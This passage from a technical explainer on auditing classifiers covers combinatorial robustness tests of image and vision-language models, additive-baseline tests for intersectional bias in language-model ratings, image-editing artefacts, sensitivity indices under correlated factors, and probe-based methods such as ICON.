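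They also ran every combination to check the predictions. The overall error in estimated accuracy was below 7%. With three factors, more than 90% of the errors at individual settings were within 10 percentage points, but 91 of the 216 settings had been in the training data. The forest was not trained on any of the 27 settings where all three factors are at level 3 or above, so these are a harder test. The error in average accuracy over these settings was up to 10.9 points, and errors at single settings can be larger than the error in their average.

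The forest can miss severe failures because it cannot predict an accuracy below the lowest in its training data. Each tree's prediction is an average of outcomes from that data. If no pair of changes lowers accuracy below 60%, the forest will predict at least 60% for all three changes together, even if the true figure is 10%.

Skipping the three-factor tests cut the number of model runs by 58%. TestifAI also stops running images at a setting once the accuracy appears stable, which increased the reduction to roughly 60–80% on the four image tasks but did not reduce the runs further on the language task.

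### Why testing pairs is not enough

Arif and colleagues also suggest that if all three pairs of factors are independent, the three factors together are probably independent too. An example based on parity (whether a number is odd or even) shows how this can fail. Suppose a classifier gets every unchanged image right, and the test images fall into four equal groups:

| Share of images | Rotated | Dimmed | Blurred |
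|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 25% | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 25% | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 25% | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Suppose also that the classifier gets an image right under several changes only if it gets the image right under each of them alone. Accuracy is then 50% for each single change and 25% for each pair. Since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, every pair passes the test for independence. The product rule predicts 12.5% for all three changes together, but the true accuracy is zero, because the classifier gets each image right under an even number of the single changes (zero or two). If that number were odd for each image (one or three), accuracy would still be 50% for single changes and 25% for pairs, but it would be 25% for all three together.

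Failures that depend on three factors are even harder to predict. If a classifier fails only when all three factors change, the one- and two-factor tests don't reveal the failure, so the product rule and the forest have no data from which to predict it. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that TestifAI's predictions may be wrong for such models, and found that adding a modest number of three-factor tests improved them. An auditor could choose these tests from the combinations most likely to occur in use.

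The auditor can also search for failures directly. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) use an evolutionary algorithm to look for settings that lower accuracy a lot while keeping the input similar to the original. To establish the best trade-offs between these two aims, they first ran all 1,296 settings of four factors on image, language and programming tasks. Some of these trade-offs changed only one factor and others changed up to four, so testing only single changes or only the most extreme combinations would have missed some of them. The algorithm found them up to 2.15 times as fast as other search methods, but finding all of them still required testing 36% to 89% of the settings. Measuring how many units the tests activated did not reliably locate these failures.

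### Joint changes to images and questions

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) follows each input through a full set of combinations instead of averaging over the inputs at each setting. Wan and Wang used 1,500 questions about images and four models that take images and text: BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. They changed each image in five ways (blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast) and each question in five ways (typos, neighbouring-key errors, confusions of similar characters, spacing and punctuation, and capital letters). Each change had four strengths, so every question had 20 image-only tests, 20 text-only tests and 400 joint tests that combined one image change with one text change. Including the unchanged inputs, the four models gave 2.6 million answers.

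Wan and Wang kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without changes and in all 40 single tests. They then counted how many of these failed at least one joint test:

| Model | Questions kept | Failed at least one joint test | Share of joint answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61.4% | 1.05% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 21.3% | 0.30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 28.7% | 0.51% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 25.8% | 0.42% |

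The last two columns differ so much because each question has 400 chances to fail. Qwen2.5-VL's 1,111 wrong answers all came from 155 questions, about seven each. If they had been spread over the questions at random, about 87% of the questions would have failed at least once. An average over all the joint tests would hide these 155 questions, as a variance share can hide a rare failure.

The percentage of questions that fail also depends on how many combinations the auditor tries. With only three image changes and three text changes (144 joint tests), the average was 16.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and 15.1% for Qwen3-VL. The models are fairly small (2.7 to 8 billion parameters), and Wan and Wang note that larger ones may give different figures.

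Because the experiment recorded only right and wrong answers, it cannot show whether the two changes interact in the margin or add up. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTest*, examined this question in similar models. They edited images and reworded texts, and kept joint failures only if the model was right on the original and on each edit alone. They predicted the joint margin by adding the separate effects of the two edits, as Alavi did for planted shortcuts. In 83.5% of 84,768 failures, the predicted margin was low enough for the model to fail. The other 16.5% required an interaction between the image and the text. An auditor who recorded margins could therefore predict most of the failures from tests of each edit alone, but many commercial models don't provide margins.

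### Which combinations to test first

Testing only the strongest changes can miss failures, because a model that withstands them may still fail on weaker ones. In *M³-Test*, 25 of the 400 joint tests for each question combine an image change and a text change that are both at full strength. Qwen2.5-VL passed all 25 on 448 questions but failed another joint test on 63 of them (14.1%), and Qwen3-VL did so on 63 of 551 (11.4%). Even when the models passed all 100 joint tests in which the two changes had equal strength, Qwen2.5-VL failed another joint test on 8.1% of those questions and Qwen3-VL on 7.1%.

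One reason is that the software generated each strength separately. A stronger typo setting changes more letters, but not necessarily the same ones. Similarly, a photograph may be brighter at one level and darker at the next. A weaker change can therefore damage a word or part of an image that a stronger one leaves intact.

Wan and Wang compared several orders for running the joint tests. The table gives the share of vulnerable questions, meaning those with at least one joint failure, that each order found within 25 queries per question:

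| Order | BLIP-2 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.7% | 40.3% | 43.2% | 43.7% |
| Pairwise covering array | 51.3% | 55.4% | 52.7% | 57.1% |
| Strongest changes first | 60.7% | 67.5% | 65.2% | 67.7% |
| Learned from the other three models | 65.9% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 80.2% |

In the covering arrays, each joint test combines values of four factors: the type and strength of the image change, and the type and strength of the text change. An array of 25 tests covers every pair of values from different factors, but a failure often needs a particular combination of all four. Wan and Wang tried 64 arrays, and for every model even the best one found fewer vulnerable questions than starting with the strongest changes. The number of tests needed to cover every pair also depends on how the auditor defines the factors. If type and strength are merged, so that the image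 change is one factor and the text change is another, covering every pair takes all 400 tests.

The learned order starts with the joint tests that the other models failed most often on different images. Testing in this order found 14.8 percentage points more of the vulnerable questions than the strongest-first order for Qwen2.5-VL, and 12.6 more for Qwen3-VL. For BLIP-2, the gain of 5.2 points was within sampling error. The advantage was larger after ten queries, when the learned order had found about 70% of the vulnerable questions for the Qwen models and the strongest-first order had found about 30%. By 200 queries, the advantage had mostly disappeared.

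The learned order takes relatively few queries only if the earlier results already exist. Screening 300 questions and running 25 joint tests on each that passed took 10,000 to 13,000 queries, while collecting the results from the other three models took 327,000 to 420,000. The learned order therefore suits a company that tests each new version of a model in the same way. An auditor with a single model and no earlier results would do better to begin with the strongest changes.

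### Noise and grading errors

With 400 chances per question, even a small rate of false failures could make many questions look vulnerable. Wan and Wang therefore reran all the joint failures of the two Qwen models, along with an equal number of joint tests that the models had passed on the same questions. For Qwen2.5-VL, 89.8% of the failures recurred and 0.27% of the passes became failures. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 90.4% and 0.64%.

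The 90% is the more informative figure. Passes outnumber failures by about 200 to one, so even a small rate of random failures could account for many of the wrong answers. But if most of them had been random, they would rarely have recurred. For the two models, 97.4% and 94.7% of the vulnerable questions failed again in at least one joint test. Each model also had 63 questions that passed every full-strength test but failed elsewhere, and 59 and 55 of these failed again.

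Repeating a test does not reveal grading errors, because a grader that wrongly rejects an acceptable synonym once will reject it again. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, graded the answers that did not match a reference exactly. Wan and Wang reviewed 71 failures from questions that had failed only one joint test, where a single grading error would change the result. They confirmed 63 (88.7%) as failures under the original labels and 57 (80.3%) after resolving disputes about synonyms, references and format. If a fifth of such failures are invalid, the share of vulnerable questions falls by only about one percentage point, from 28.7% to 27.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 25.8% to 24.8% for Qwen3-VL. The review did not cover questions that failed several joint tests, and a single misjudged synonym may account for all of a question's failures.

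Two changes together can also alter the correct answer when neither does so alone. Duan and colleagues found this in 8.3% of their 110,152 candidate joint failures. The risk is probably lower in *M³-Test*, where the text changes affect only spelling and format. Two annotators judged that all 300 altered questions in a sample had kept their meaning, but they did not check the questions together with the altered images.

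## Telling a real interaction from a false alarm

A classifier can do worse under two changes together than under either one alone simply because their effects add, so this pattern doesn't by itself show an interaction. The additive classifier in the earlier 2×2 table did worst on images that were both rotated and dim, but its interaction was zero.

*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) examines this mistake in audits that test whether language models treat people with several marginalised identities differently. Many of these audits flag a subgroup if it fares worse than each of its identities does alone.

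### Why "worse than either part" is not enough

Suppose a language model rates the anxiety and depression of people described to it. Compared with a Hindu man, it gives a Hindu woman 3 more points of anxiety and a Muslim man 4 more points of depression. If the two effects simply add, a Muslim woman gets both increases, and the distance between her scores and the Hindu man's is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The usual rule flags an interaction because 5 is larger than either 3 or 4, even though the factors don't interact.

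Write *u* and *v* for the shifts due to the two identities, each a list of changes in all the scores. If the shifts add, the combination lies farther from the reference than either part exactly when

u · v > −½ min(|u|², |v|²),

where u · v multiplies the matching entries and sums the products. For two shifts of equal length, this holds whenever the angle between them is less than 120 degrees. If there is only one score, such as accuracy, it holds for any two changes that both lower the score.

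The rule can also miss a real interaction. Suppose rotation raises a logit by 4 and dimming lowers it by 4. If the effects were additive, applying both would leave the logit unchanged. An interaction of 2 would instead leave it 2 away from its baseline value. Because this shift is smaller than the one from either change alone, the rule does not flag the interaction.

### The additive prediction and its null

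Rahul and colleagues instead compare each subgroup with an additive prediction. They fit a linear regression that has a coefficient for every value of every attribute but no interaction terms. If person *i* has scores y_i and the regression predicts ŷ_i, the residual y_i − ŷ_i contains noise and any interaction. A subgroup's residual distance is the length of its average residual:

δ = | average of (y_i − ŷ_i) over the subgroup |.

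For the Muslim woman in the example, δ is zero apart from noise. The regression includes all the attributes, not just the two that define the subgroup. Otherwise, a subgroup that happened to contain more poor people than usual would seem to have an interaction.

Noise makes δ positive even when nothing interacts, so the auditor needs to know how large δ can get by chance. Auditors often shuffle the identity labels, so that each person keeps their scores but receives someone else's identities. Shuffling removes the main effects along with the interactions, so it tests whether identity matters at all.

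The Freedman–Lane method removes only the interactions. Freedman and Lane proposed it in 1983 as another way to interpret a reported significance level, and it has since become a standard test for linear models, according to *Covariate-adjusted Fisher randomization tests for the average treatment effect* (2020). The version that Rahul and colleagues use has four steps:

1. Fit the additive model and keep each person's predicted scores.
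2. Flip the sign of each person's residual at random and add it back to the prediction.
3. Fit the additive model again to these new scores and recompute δ for every subgroup.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (2,000 in the main analysis).

The predictions preserve the main effects. An interaction pushes the residuals of a whole subgroup in the same direction, and randomly flipping the residuals' signs cancels this push. The method assumes that different people's residuals are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. *Multiple testing* (2026) notes that the method can be more reliable than the classical test when the noise is not normal or varies in size. *Permutation testing in high-dimensional linear models* (2020) reports that when the noise is normal, the method's false-alarm rate and power stay very close to those of the classical test.

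An audit of many subgroups also needs a stricter threshold. Testing each of 738 subgroups at the 5% level would produce about 37 false alarms. To set the threshold, Rahul and colleagues first convert each δ to a z-score, which makes small, noisy subgroups comparable with large ones. They record the largest z-score in each null dataset and flag a subgroup only if its z-score exceeds 95% of these maxima. The chance of any false alarm in the whole audit should then be about 5%.

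### Tests on data with known interactions

To compare the methods, Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets from the answers of three language models. They kept the effect of each attribute and removed all interactions, so every flag was a false alarm. They then planted interactions of a known size to see how many each method would find. In the table, "excess", which the usual rule uses as its measure, is how much farther a subgroup lies from the overall average than the more distant of its two parts.

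| Measure | Null | Datasets with a false alarm | False subgroups per dataset | Planted interactions found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess | Shuffled labels | 100% | 66.1 | 47.9% | 6% |
| Excess | Freedman–Lane | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32.4% | 99% |
| Residual distance | Freedman–Lane | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84.4% | 99% |

The false alarms came from shuffling the labels. Main effects alone make the excess positive for about three quarters of the subgroups, and shuffling removes those effects. The Freedman–Lane null fixes this, but the excess then detects only 32% of the planted interactions, compared with 84% for the residual distance. The excess works well if an interaction points in the same direction as the subgroup's overall shift. When a planted interaction of 0.8 standard deviations was at a right angle to that shift, the excess detected it 35% of the time and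 the residual distance 97%.

The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the planted interactions copied a pattern the method had found in real answers. Its false-alarm rate was also above the 5% target, at 8.7%, but was between 2.6% and 7.0% in 22 larger tests of 500 datasets each.

An ordinary regression that tested each score separately for interactions did nearly as well, as long as its standard errors allowed for unequal noise. It raised a false alarm in 9.3% of the datasets and found 75.6% of the planted interactions. Much of the improvement therefore comes simply from using an additive baseline. When the whole interaction was in one questionnaire item, the regression found 97% of the planted cases, but about half of its flags were false. The residual distance found 53%, because averaging over many items dilutes a change in one of them.

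### The audit of 13 language models

For the real audit, Rahul and colleagues generated 10,000 fictional Indian personas with six attributes: gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. Thirteen open language models rated each persona on 82 questionnaire items. On average, the usual rule with shuffled labels flagged 7.1% of the 738 subgroups (52), and the residual distance flagged 3.0% (22). Only about nine subgroups per model were on both lists, so besides removing false alarms, the residual distance flagged subgroups that the usual rule had not.

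In every model, the largest interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation. To confirm them, Rahul and colleagues used quartets, in which the same persona appears with neither label changed, with each one changed alone, and with both changed. Changing "man" to "transgender person" and "heterosexual" to "queer" produced an interaction in all 13 models. For calibration, they also paired a small step in age with a small step in class, which they did not expect to interact. The interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation was typically about five times as large as the one for this pair.

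Quartets also revealed an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models. The main test could not detect it because too few personas had each combination, so an unflagged subgroup may just be too small to test. An image auditor can likewise test a rare combination by running the same photographs at all four combinations of the two factors.

A single flagged interaction is weak evidence of a real one. In five models tested on new personas, only about half of the flagged subgroups were significant again, although the new sample was half as large and so less likely to detect small interactions. The direction of an interaction also depended on the prompt's wording. With the original prompts, 10 of the 13 models attributed less anxiety to queer transgender personas than the separate effects of the two labels would predict. With two sets of reworded prompts, only 5 of 12 and 1 of 12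 models did.

### Rounded scores

The error rates in the table are for continuous scores, but questionnaire answers are whole numbers. Rounding can create an interaction in the answers even when the effects simply add in the hidden score. Rahul and colleagues give the example of a hidden score of 2.2, which rounds to 2. If each of two attributes adds 0.2, the rounded answer stays at 2 for a persona with one of them (hidden score 2.4) and rises to 3 for a persona with both (2.6).

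The new method raised a false alarm in 20% of 150 rounded datasets with no planted interactions, not counting flags in subgroups where rounding alone creates an interaction large enough to detect. Including those flags raises the rate to 40%. The published alternatives raised false alarms in 73% to 100% of the datasets, even without those flags. When Rahul and colleagues kept the rounded noise but made the expected answers exactly additive, the new method's rate fell to 4.7%. So the test works on rounded answers, but the interactions it finds may not exist in the underlying score.

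Rounding probably explains a minority of the flags in the real audit. It created a detectable interaction in about three of the 738 subgroups per dataset, while an item-by-item analysis of the real answers flagged 55 subgroups per model. An image classifier's correctness is also a rounded score, because it can take only two values.

### An illustration with rotation and brightness

The following numbers are invented. An auditor has 4,000 weld photographs and assigns each at random to one of four settings, with 1,000 photographs per setting. The score is the margin, and its averages are:

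| | Normal light | Dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | 6 | 2 |
| Rotated | 3 | −3 |

The additive prediction for rotated, dim images is 3 + 2 − 6 = −1. The measured average is −3, so the interaction is −2. An additive model fitted to all four averages misses each by 0.5, a quarter of the interaction's size, so δ is 0.5 in every cell.

Suppose the margins within each setting have a standard deviation of 4. After random sign flips, about 95% of the null interactions lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so an interaction of −2 is very unlikely to be noise. If the average margin for rotated, dim images had been −1.2, the interaction would have been −0.2, well within that range, even though rotation and dimming together would still have been worse than either alone. Shuffling the settings among the photographs instead would turn the main effects into extra noise and widen the range to about ±0.6, so the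 test would miss more small interactions.

If the auditor instead runs every photograph at all four settings, residuals from the same photograph are not independent, so the auditor should compute one interaction and flip one sign per photograph. This design is usually more precise because differences between welds cancel. Either analysis should treat each class separately.

Five levels of each factor give 25 combinations to test. If the tests were independent, checking each at the 5% level would give a 72% chance of at least one false alarm, so the auditor needs the rule based on the largest z-score.

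One strong interaction can also make other combinations appear to interact. Suppose accuracy in a five-by-five table is additive except at one combination, where it is 10 points lower. A fitted additive model then leaves a residual of −6.4 points at that combination, +1.6 at the eight others in its row and column, and −0.4 at the remaining 16. Rahul and colleagues encountered this problem in the table of gender identity and orientation. When they added a term for the strongest combination to the additive model, the interaction between "man" and "queer" remained significant in only 4 of the 12 models that had shown it.

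### Side effects of editing images

An interaction that passes these tests may still come from the editing software. Rotating a photograph leaves empty corners, which *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) fills with black pixels by default. If the software then brightens the image by multiplying every pixel value, the corners stay black while everything else gets lighter. The contrast at the edge of the picture therefore depends on both the rotation and the brightening.

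*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested a network on small photographs randomly rotated by up to 30 degrees, shifted by up to 3 pixels, or both. Accuracy was 92.6% on unchanged images, 75.4% after rotation, 88.5% after shifting and 60.9% after both. If the two losses added, accuracy after both would be 71.3%, so the interaction is about −10 points. But both edits push part of the picture out of the frame and fill the gap with black, which may account for some of the interaction.

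To check whether lost content explained the errors, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border to the images before training and testing, so that the edits no longer cut anything off. The joint loss of accuracy shrank from 31.7 to 21.6 points, but on ImageNet it grew from 12.6 to 27.0 points. The networks were vulnerable with or without the border, but the size of the loss depended heavily on it. They also tried filling the gaps with a mirror image of the picture. Accuracy dropped significantly when a network trained with one kind of filling was tested with the other.

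One remedy is to give every image the same border. *TSS* (2020) blacks out everything outside a central circle after each rotation, and an auditor can do the same to the unrotated images. Another is to crop each rotated image to the largest upright rectangle without blank areas, but this makes objects look larger once the crop is resized. For a square image rotated by 30 degrees, the crop has 73% of the original side length, so objects appear 1.37 times as large. To keep their size constant, the auditor should crop every image, including the unrotated ones, as tightly as the largest angle requires.

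A rotated photograph can carry traces of the rotation even after a clean crop. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (Woehrer, 2026) describes networks trained to estimate how far a photograph had been turned. JPEG compression leaves a faint grid of 8-by-8-pixel blocks, which turns with the photograph. One network's average error rose from 2.84 to 24.45 degrees when Woehrer saved the rotated test images as JPEGs again, which largely overwrote the turned grid.

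To confirm the cause, Woehrer tested the network on rotated noise textures with no content. Because the grid looks the same after a quarter turn, the network could recover the angle only up to a multiple of 90 degrees. It came within 5 degrees of the right answer for 96.1% of textures with a strong grid and 12.9% of those without a grid, close to the 11.1% expected by chance. These networks had learned to predict the angle, so ordinary classifiers may not respond to the grid at all. Saving every audit image again after editing, including the unrotated ones, is still an easy precaution.

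Brightness and contrast can interact because pixel values cannot exceed 255. Suppose a crack is visible only because two neighbouring areas have values of 180 and 190. One edit adds 40 to every value, and another stretches the values away from 128 by a factor of 1.5:

| Edit | Darker area | Lighter area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 190 | 10 |
| Brightness | 220 | 230 | 10 |
| Contrast | 206 | 221 | 15 |
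| Brightness, then contrast | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Contrast, then brightness | 246 | 255 | 9 |

The crack remains visible when the software only brightens the image or only raises the contrast, but it disappears when the software brightens the image and then raises the contrast. Real cameras also overexpose, so clipped images may belong in the audit. The auditor should report the share of clipped pixels at each setting and repeat the analysis on a range without clipping.

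The table also shows that the order of the edits matters. It makes sense to apply them in the order their effects arise in a real photograph, with camera angle and lighting first, then sensor noise, then compression. Running a sample of images in another order shows how much of the interaction depends on it.

### Placebo edits

A placebo edit goes through the same software steps as the real edit but leaves the factor unchanged. For example, rotating an image by 30 degrees and back leaves it upright, but with some blur and damaged corners. The auditor can build a second 2×2 table with this placebo in place of the rotation. If the placebo's interaction with dim light is nearly as large as the rotation's, image damage is the likely cause of both. Because the placebo resamples the image twice, it may overstate the blur from a single rotation.

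Alavi found that slight changes in brightness and blur were too weak a comparison for background swaps. One reason is that the tests used images with extremely high or low margins, and almost any large edit tends to move such margins back towards the middle. In the Waterbirds benchmark, replacing a background with another of the same type lowered the margin by about 2, compared with about 9 for a swap between land and water.

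The weak comparison also made repaired models look faulty. Alavi retrained models to ignore certain shortcuts, then tested them again for the same shortcuts. With the weak comparison, 9 of 28 tests were still positive. With placebo edits of the same kind for comparison, none were. Alavi also measured the false-alarm rate directly by replacing the real edit with a second placebo. The weak comparison gave 14 false alarms in 64 tests, and the comparison with same-kind placebos gave none. Some edits, such as adding a watermark to an image that has none, have no obvious placebo.

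### Checking that edits are valid

A placebo does not reveal whether the real edit changed the correct answer. To test for this problem, Alavi included an edit that pasted in a bird of the other class but kept the old label. This edit changed the logits a lot, as a shortcut would, and the two could be told apart only by inspecting the edited images. All 50 inspected bird swaps were invalid, while none of the 50 background swaps were.

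If a check of 50 edits finds none invalid, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%, of all edits are invalid. Suppose 10% of the edits change the classifier's decision. If 5.8% of the edits are invalid, the rate among valid edits could be as low as 4.5%, if all the invalid edits change the decision, or as high as 10.6%, if none do.

Automatic checks can be too lenient. In another of Alavi's experiments, a network proposed edits that painted over the object, and CLIP still accepted 79% to 92% of them as valid. Edits can also fail to change what they should. When a generative model edited the backgrounds, only 14% to 43% of the accepted images had a different type of background.

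Failed edits shrink measured interactions even more than main effects. If each of two edits works on 40% of images, independently of the other, both work on only 16%. A main effect would then appear at 40% of its true size in a baseline sweep, and a 26-point interaction would appear as about 4 points.

The auditor should check the joint edits as well as the single ones. Inspectors can label a sample from all four settings without seeing the original photographs. If they are right on 99% of the unchanged images, 99% of the rotated ones, 98% of the dim ones and 80% of those with both changes, the interaction in their accuracy is 80 − 99 − 98 + 99 = −18 points. An interaction of similar size in the classifier would then be weak evidence of a fault.

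## Audits that use observed data, internal states or attribution maps

An auditor cannot edit every factor. Software can brighten a scan, but it cannot easily produce the scan that a different machine would have made of the same patient. For factors such as scanner type, the auditor often has only an archive of images labeled with the machine, the hospital, and the patient's age and sex. The auditor can run the classifier on any of these images but cannot choose how the factors combine.

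The estimators described so far need scores at settings that the auditor picks. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (Vannucci, 2026) avoids this requirement by training a second model to predict the score from the recorded factors. The auditor can query that model at any setting, and an averaged sweep of its predictions gives the first-order index. But the method assumes that the factors are independent, which is rarely true in an archive.

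### Correlated factors

Suppose a hospital with an old, noisy scanner treats mostly elderly patients. Swapping columns between two samples would pair noisy scans with young patients, a combination the archive hardly contains. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) notes that the mixed rows no longer follow the joint distribution of the factors, and suggests drawing the replacement values from their distribution given the values that stay fixed.

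The division of the variance also breaks down, because it relies on the separate effects being uncorrelated. Let X₁ be the noise level and X₂ the patient's age, both scaled to have variance 1, and let ρ be their correlation. If the logit is Y = X₁ + bX₂, then

Var(Y) = 1 + b² + 2ρb.

The last term exists only because the two factors vary together, so it belongs to neither of them alone. For normally distributed factors, Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, derive formulas that here become

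S₁ = (1 + ρb)² / Var(Y) and T₁ = (1 − ρ²) / Var(Y)

S₂ = (b + ρ)² / Var(Y) and T₂ = b²(1 − ρ²) / Var(Y).

With b = 1 and no correlation, all four indices are 0.5. With a correlation of 0.8, both first-order indices rise to 0.9 and both total indices fall to 0.1. A factor's first-order index now includes the variance it predicts through its correlation with the other factor, while its total index includes only the variance the factor adds once the other is known. If the correlation is perfect, both total indices are zero, as Cho and Joseph point out, although the logit depends on both factors. A total index of zero therefore doesn't rule out that the logit depends on a factor when the factors are correlated.

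The gap between the two indices also stops measuring interaction when factors are correlated. Iooss and Prieur analyse Y = X₁ + X₂X₃, in which X₃ matters only through its interaction with X₂. If all three factors have variance 1 and the correlation between X₁ and X₃ is about 0.71, their formulas give 0.25 for both of X₃'s indices, so the gap is zero despite the interaction.

### Sharing out what factors have in common

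The Shapley values described earlier, also called Shapley effects, remain well defined when factors are correlated. None is negative, and they add up to 1. With two factors, noise can be added first, where it explains a fraction S₁ of the variance, or second, where it adds T₁. Its Shapley effect is the average of the two, which is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5 in the example.

However, a factor that the classifier ignores can still receive a share of the variance. If b = 0, age doesn't affect the logit, yet its Shapley effect is ρ²/2, or 0.32. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) call this "Shapley's joke" in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* and propose a different rule. With two factors, their proportional marginal effects divide the variance in proportion to the total indices, so a factor with a total index of zero gets nothing if the other's is positive. With more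 factors, the rule averages over all orders of the factors, as Shapley effects do, but weights them unequally.

For a correlation of 0.8, the four measures of age are:

| Weight of age in the logit (b) | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect | Proportional marginal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |

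Herin and colleagues designed their measure for models whose inputs fully determine the output. Recorded factors do not fully determine a classifier's logit, because two patients with the same age, sex and scanner still have different scans. In October 2026, Cho and Joseph adapted the measure to such noisy data and called it PRIME (proportional inclusive marginal effects). PRIME first selects factors by adding them one at a time as long as they clearly improve the prediction of the score, then dropping those whose removal barely worsens it. It applies the proportional rule to the remaining factors and assigns zero to the rest.

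The selection also saves computation. The proportional rule uses the explained variance of every subset of factors, and there are about a million subsets for 20 factors but only 32 if five remain. The rule can also keep weak factors that survive the selection from being assigned a large effect because they correlate with strong ones. In Cho and Joseph's example, Y = X₁ + X₂ + 0.001X₃, with a correlation of 0.9 between X₁ and X₃. The Shapley effect of X₃ is 0.20, while its proportional marginal effect is 0.0000005.

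Both measures can still mislead if the record is incomplete. Suppose a classifier responds to a text marker that only one hospital prints on its scans. If the archive lists the hospital but not the marker, both measures attribute the marker's effect to the hospital. They can also attribute an effect to a scanner because sicker patients use it, so the auditor should include the correct label among the factors. Neither measure isolates interactions, since each combines a factor's main effect, its interactions and its correlations in one number.

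### Linear probes

A factor that can't be edited can also be audited through the network's internal states. A linear probe is a linear or logistic regression that predicts the factor from a layer's activations, the numbers that its units produce. A successful probe shows only that the factor can be predicted from those activations. Later layers may ignore this information, and the probe may be relying on something correlated with the factor.

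Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compared probes on biased and balanced classifiers trained to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. The biased training set of 10,000 images included only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. The rest showed blond women or men who were not blond. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. The AUC for gender was 0.982 for the biased network and 0.972 for one trained on roughly balanced data, although the biased network was much less accurate on its worst group.

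For the same type of network trained on chest X-rays, the probe's AUC for the patient's sex was 0.924 after biased training and 0.909 after balanced training. For a different type of network, the AUC was 0.877 after biased training and 0.758 after balanced training. So bias in the training data can make a factor easier to read, but one cannot tell from a high AUC alone whether the training data were biased.

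A concept activation vector is a direction in the layer's activation space that represents the factor. It extends the probe by letting the auditor measure how the output responds when the activations move along that direction. The direction may still mix the factor with its correlates, because it comes from the same archive.

### ICON step by step

ICON, which Rane and colleagues introduced in August 2026, considers all the recorded factors together. It estimates how much of a layer's variance each factor explains, as follows:

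1. Record the layer's activations for every audit image. List all the recorded factors and the correct label in a table, and standardise every column.
2. Find a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the factors that have the largest possible covariance. Subtract what this pair accounts for and repeat, until a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance. Statisticians call this partial least squares.
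3. For each pair, compute the share of the layer's variance that the factors explain through it.
4. Divide this share among the factors. Rank them by the size of their weights in the pair and add them to a regression in that order, starting with the largest. Each factor gets only the additional variance that it explains.
5. Add up each factor's shares over all the pairs, and report the remaining variance as unexplained.

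The fourth step assigns the variance that factors share. Suppose sex alone explains 40% of the variance in one weighted sum of activations, income alone explains 20%, and the two together explain 42%. If sex has the larger weight, ICON assigns 40 percentage points to sex and 2 to income. Examining each factor separately would assign them 40 and 20, and Shapley values would assign them 31 and 11.

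Rane and colleagues describe this rule as a convention that suits screening because it reduces false alarms from correlated factors. However, the rule can also attribute a dependence to the wrong factor. If the archive records income inaccurately and sex accurately, most of a dependence on income may be attributed to sex.

To test ICON against a known answer, Rane and colleagues generated small images of coloured shapes and trained 90 networks on them. Only 15 of the 100 candidate factors influenced the images. They defined a factor's true importance as the share of a layer's variance produced by setting that factor to different values, averaged over the other factors. The error was half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, so an error of 0.34 means that a method assigned 34% of the importance to the wrong factors.

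| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Second before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON's advantage is limited to the internal layers. At the logit, the best alternative was partial R², the drop in explained variance when the auditor removes one factor from an ordinary regression. ICON also needs fewer images. In the last layer before the logit, its error levelled off at about 250 images, while partial R² needed about 5,000 to reach the same accuracy. The comparison is less fair to linear probes, because Rane and colleagues had to rescale the probes' scores, which are not shares of variance.

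In the skin-cancer test described earlier, a probe assigned up to 12% of the importance to a microscope artefact that the classifier had never seen in training. ICON assigned it less than 1% in the last two layers in all nine versions of the audit data, in which the artefact's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON also detected real shortcuts. When Rane and colleagues increased the share of melanoma training images containing the artefact from 0% to 90%, ICON's estimate at the logits rose from about 0% to 43%.

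The early layers of both the clean and the affected classifiers encoded the artefact, since it was visible in the audit images. Only the affected classifier still encoded it in the later layers. An auditor should therefore apply ICON to several layers and follow each factor towards the output.

Rane and colleagues also audited a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan. After age itself, the probe ranked employment status highest, presumably because retired people tend to be older. ICON attributed almost none of the network's estimate to employment status. To see which method was right, the team tested whether the estimate still depended on each of eight factors once age and the other seven were known. The test found dependence on three factors, the same three that ICON had ranked highest after age. All three dependences were tiny, and the largest accounted for 0.4% of the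 variance in the estimate.

ICON accounts for the other factors but does not measure interactions, because its regressions are linear and contain no products of factors. Suppose a newer scanner raises a unit's activation for women and lowers it equally for men. In a balanced archive, the scanner's average effect is zero, so ICON counts this variance as unexplained. An auditor who suspects such an interaction could add the product of scanner and sex to the table as another column. The true importance in the simulation also left out interactions, so ICON's low errors there do not show how it handles them.

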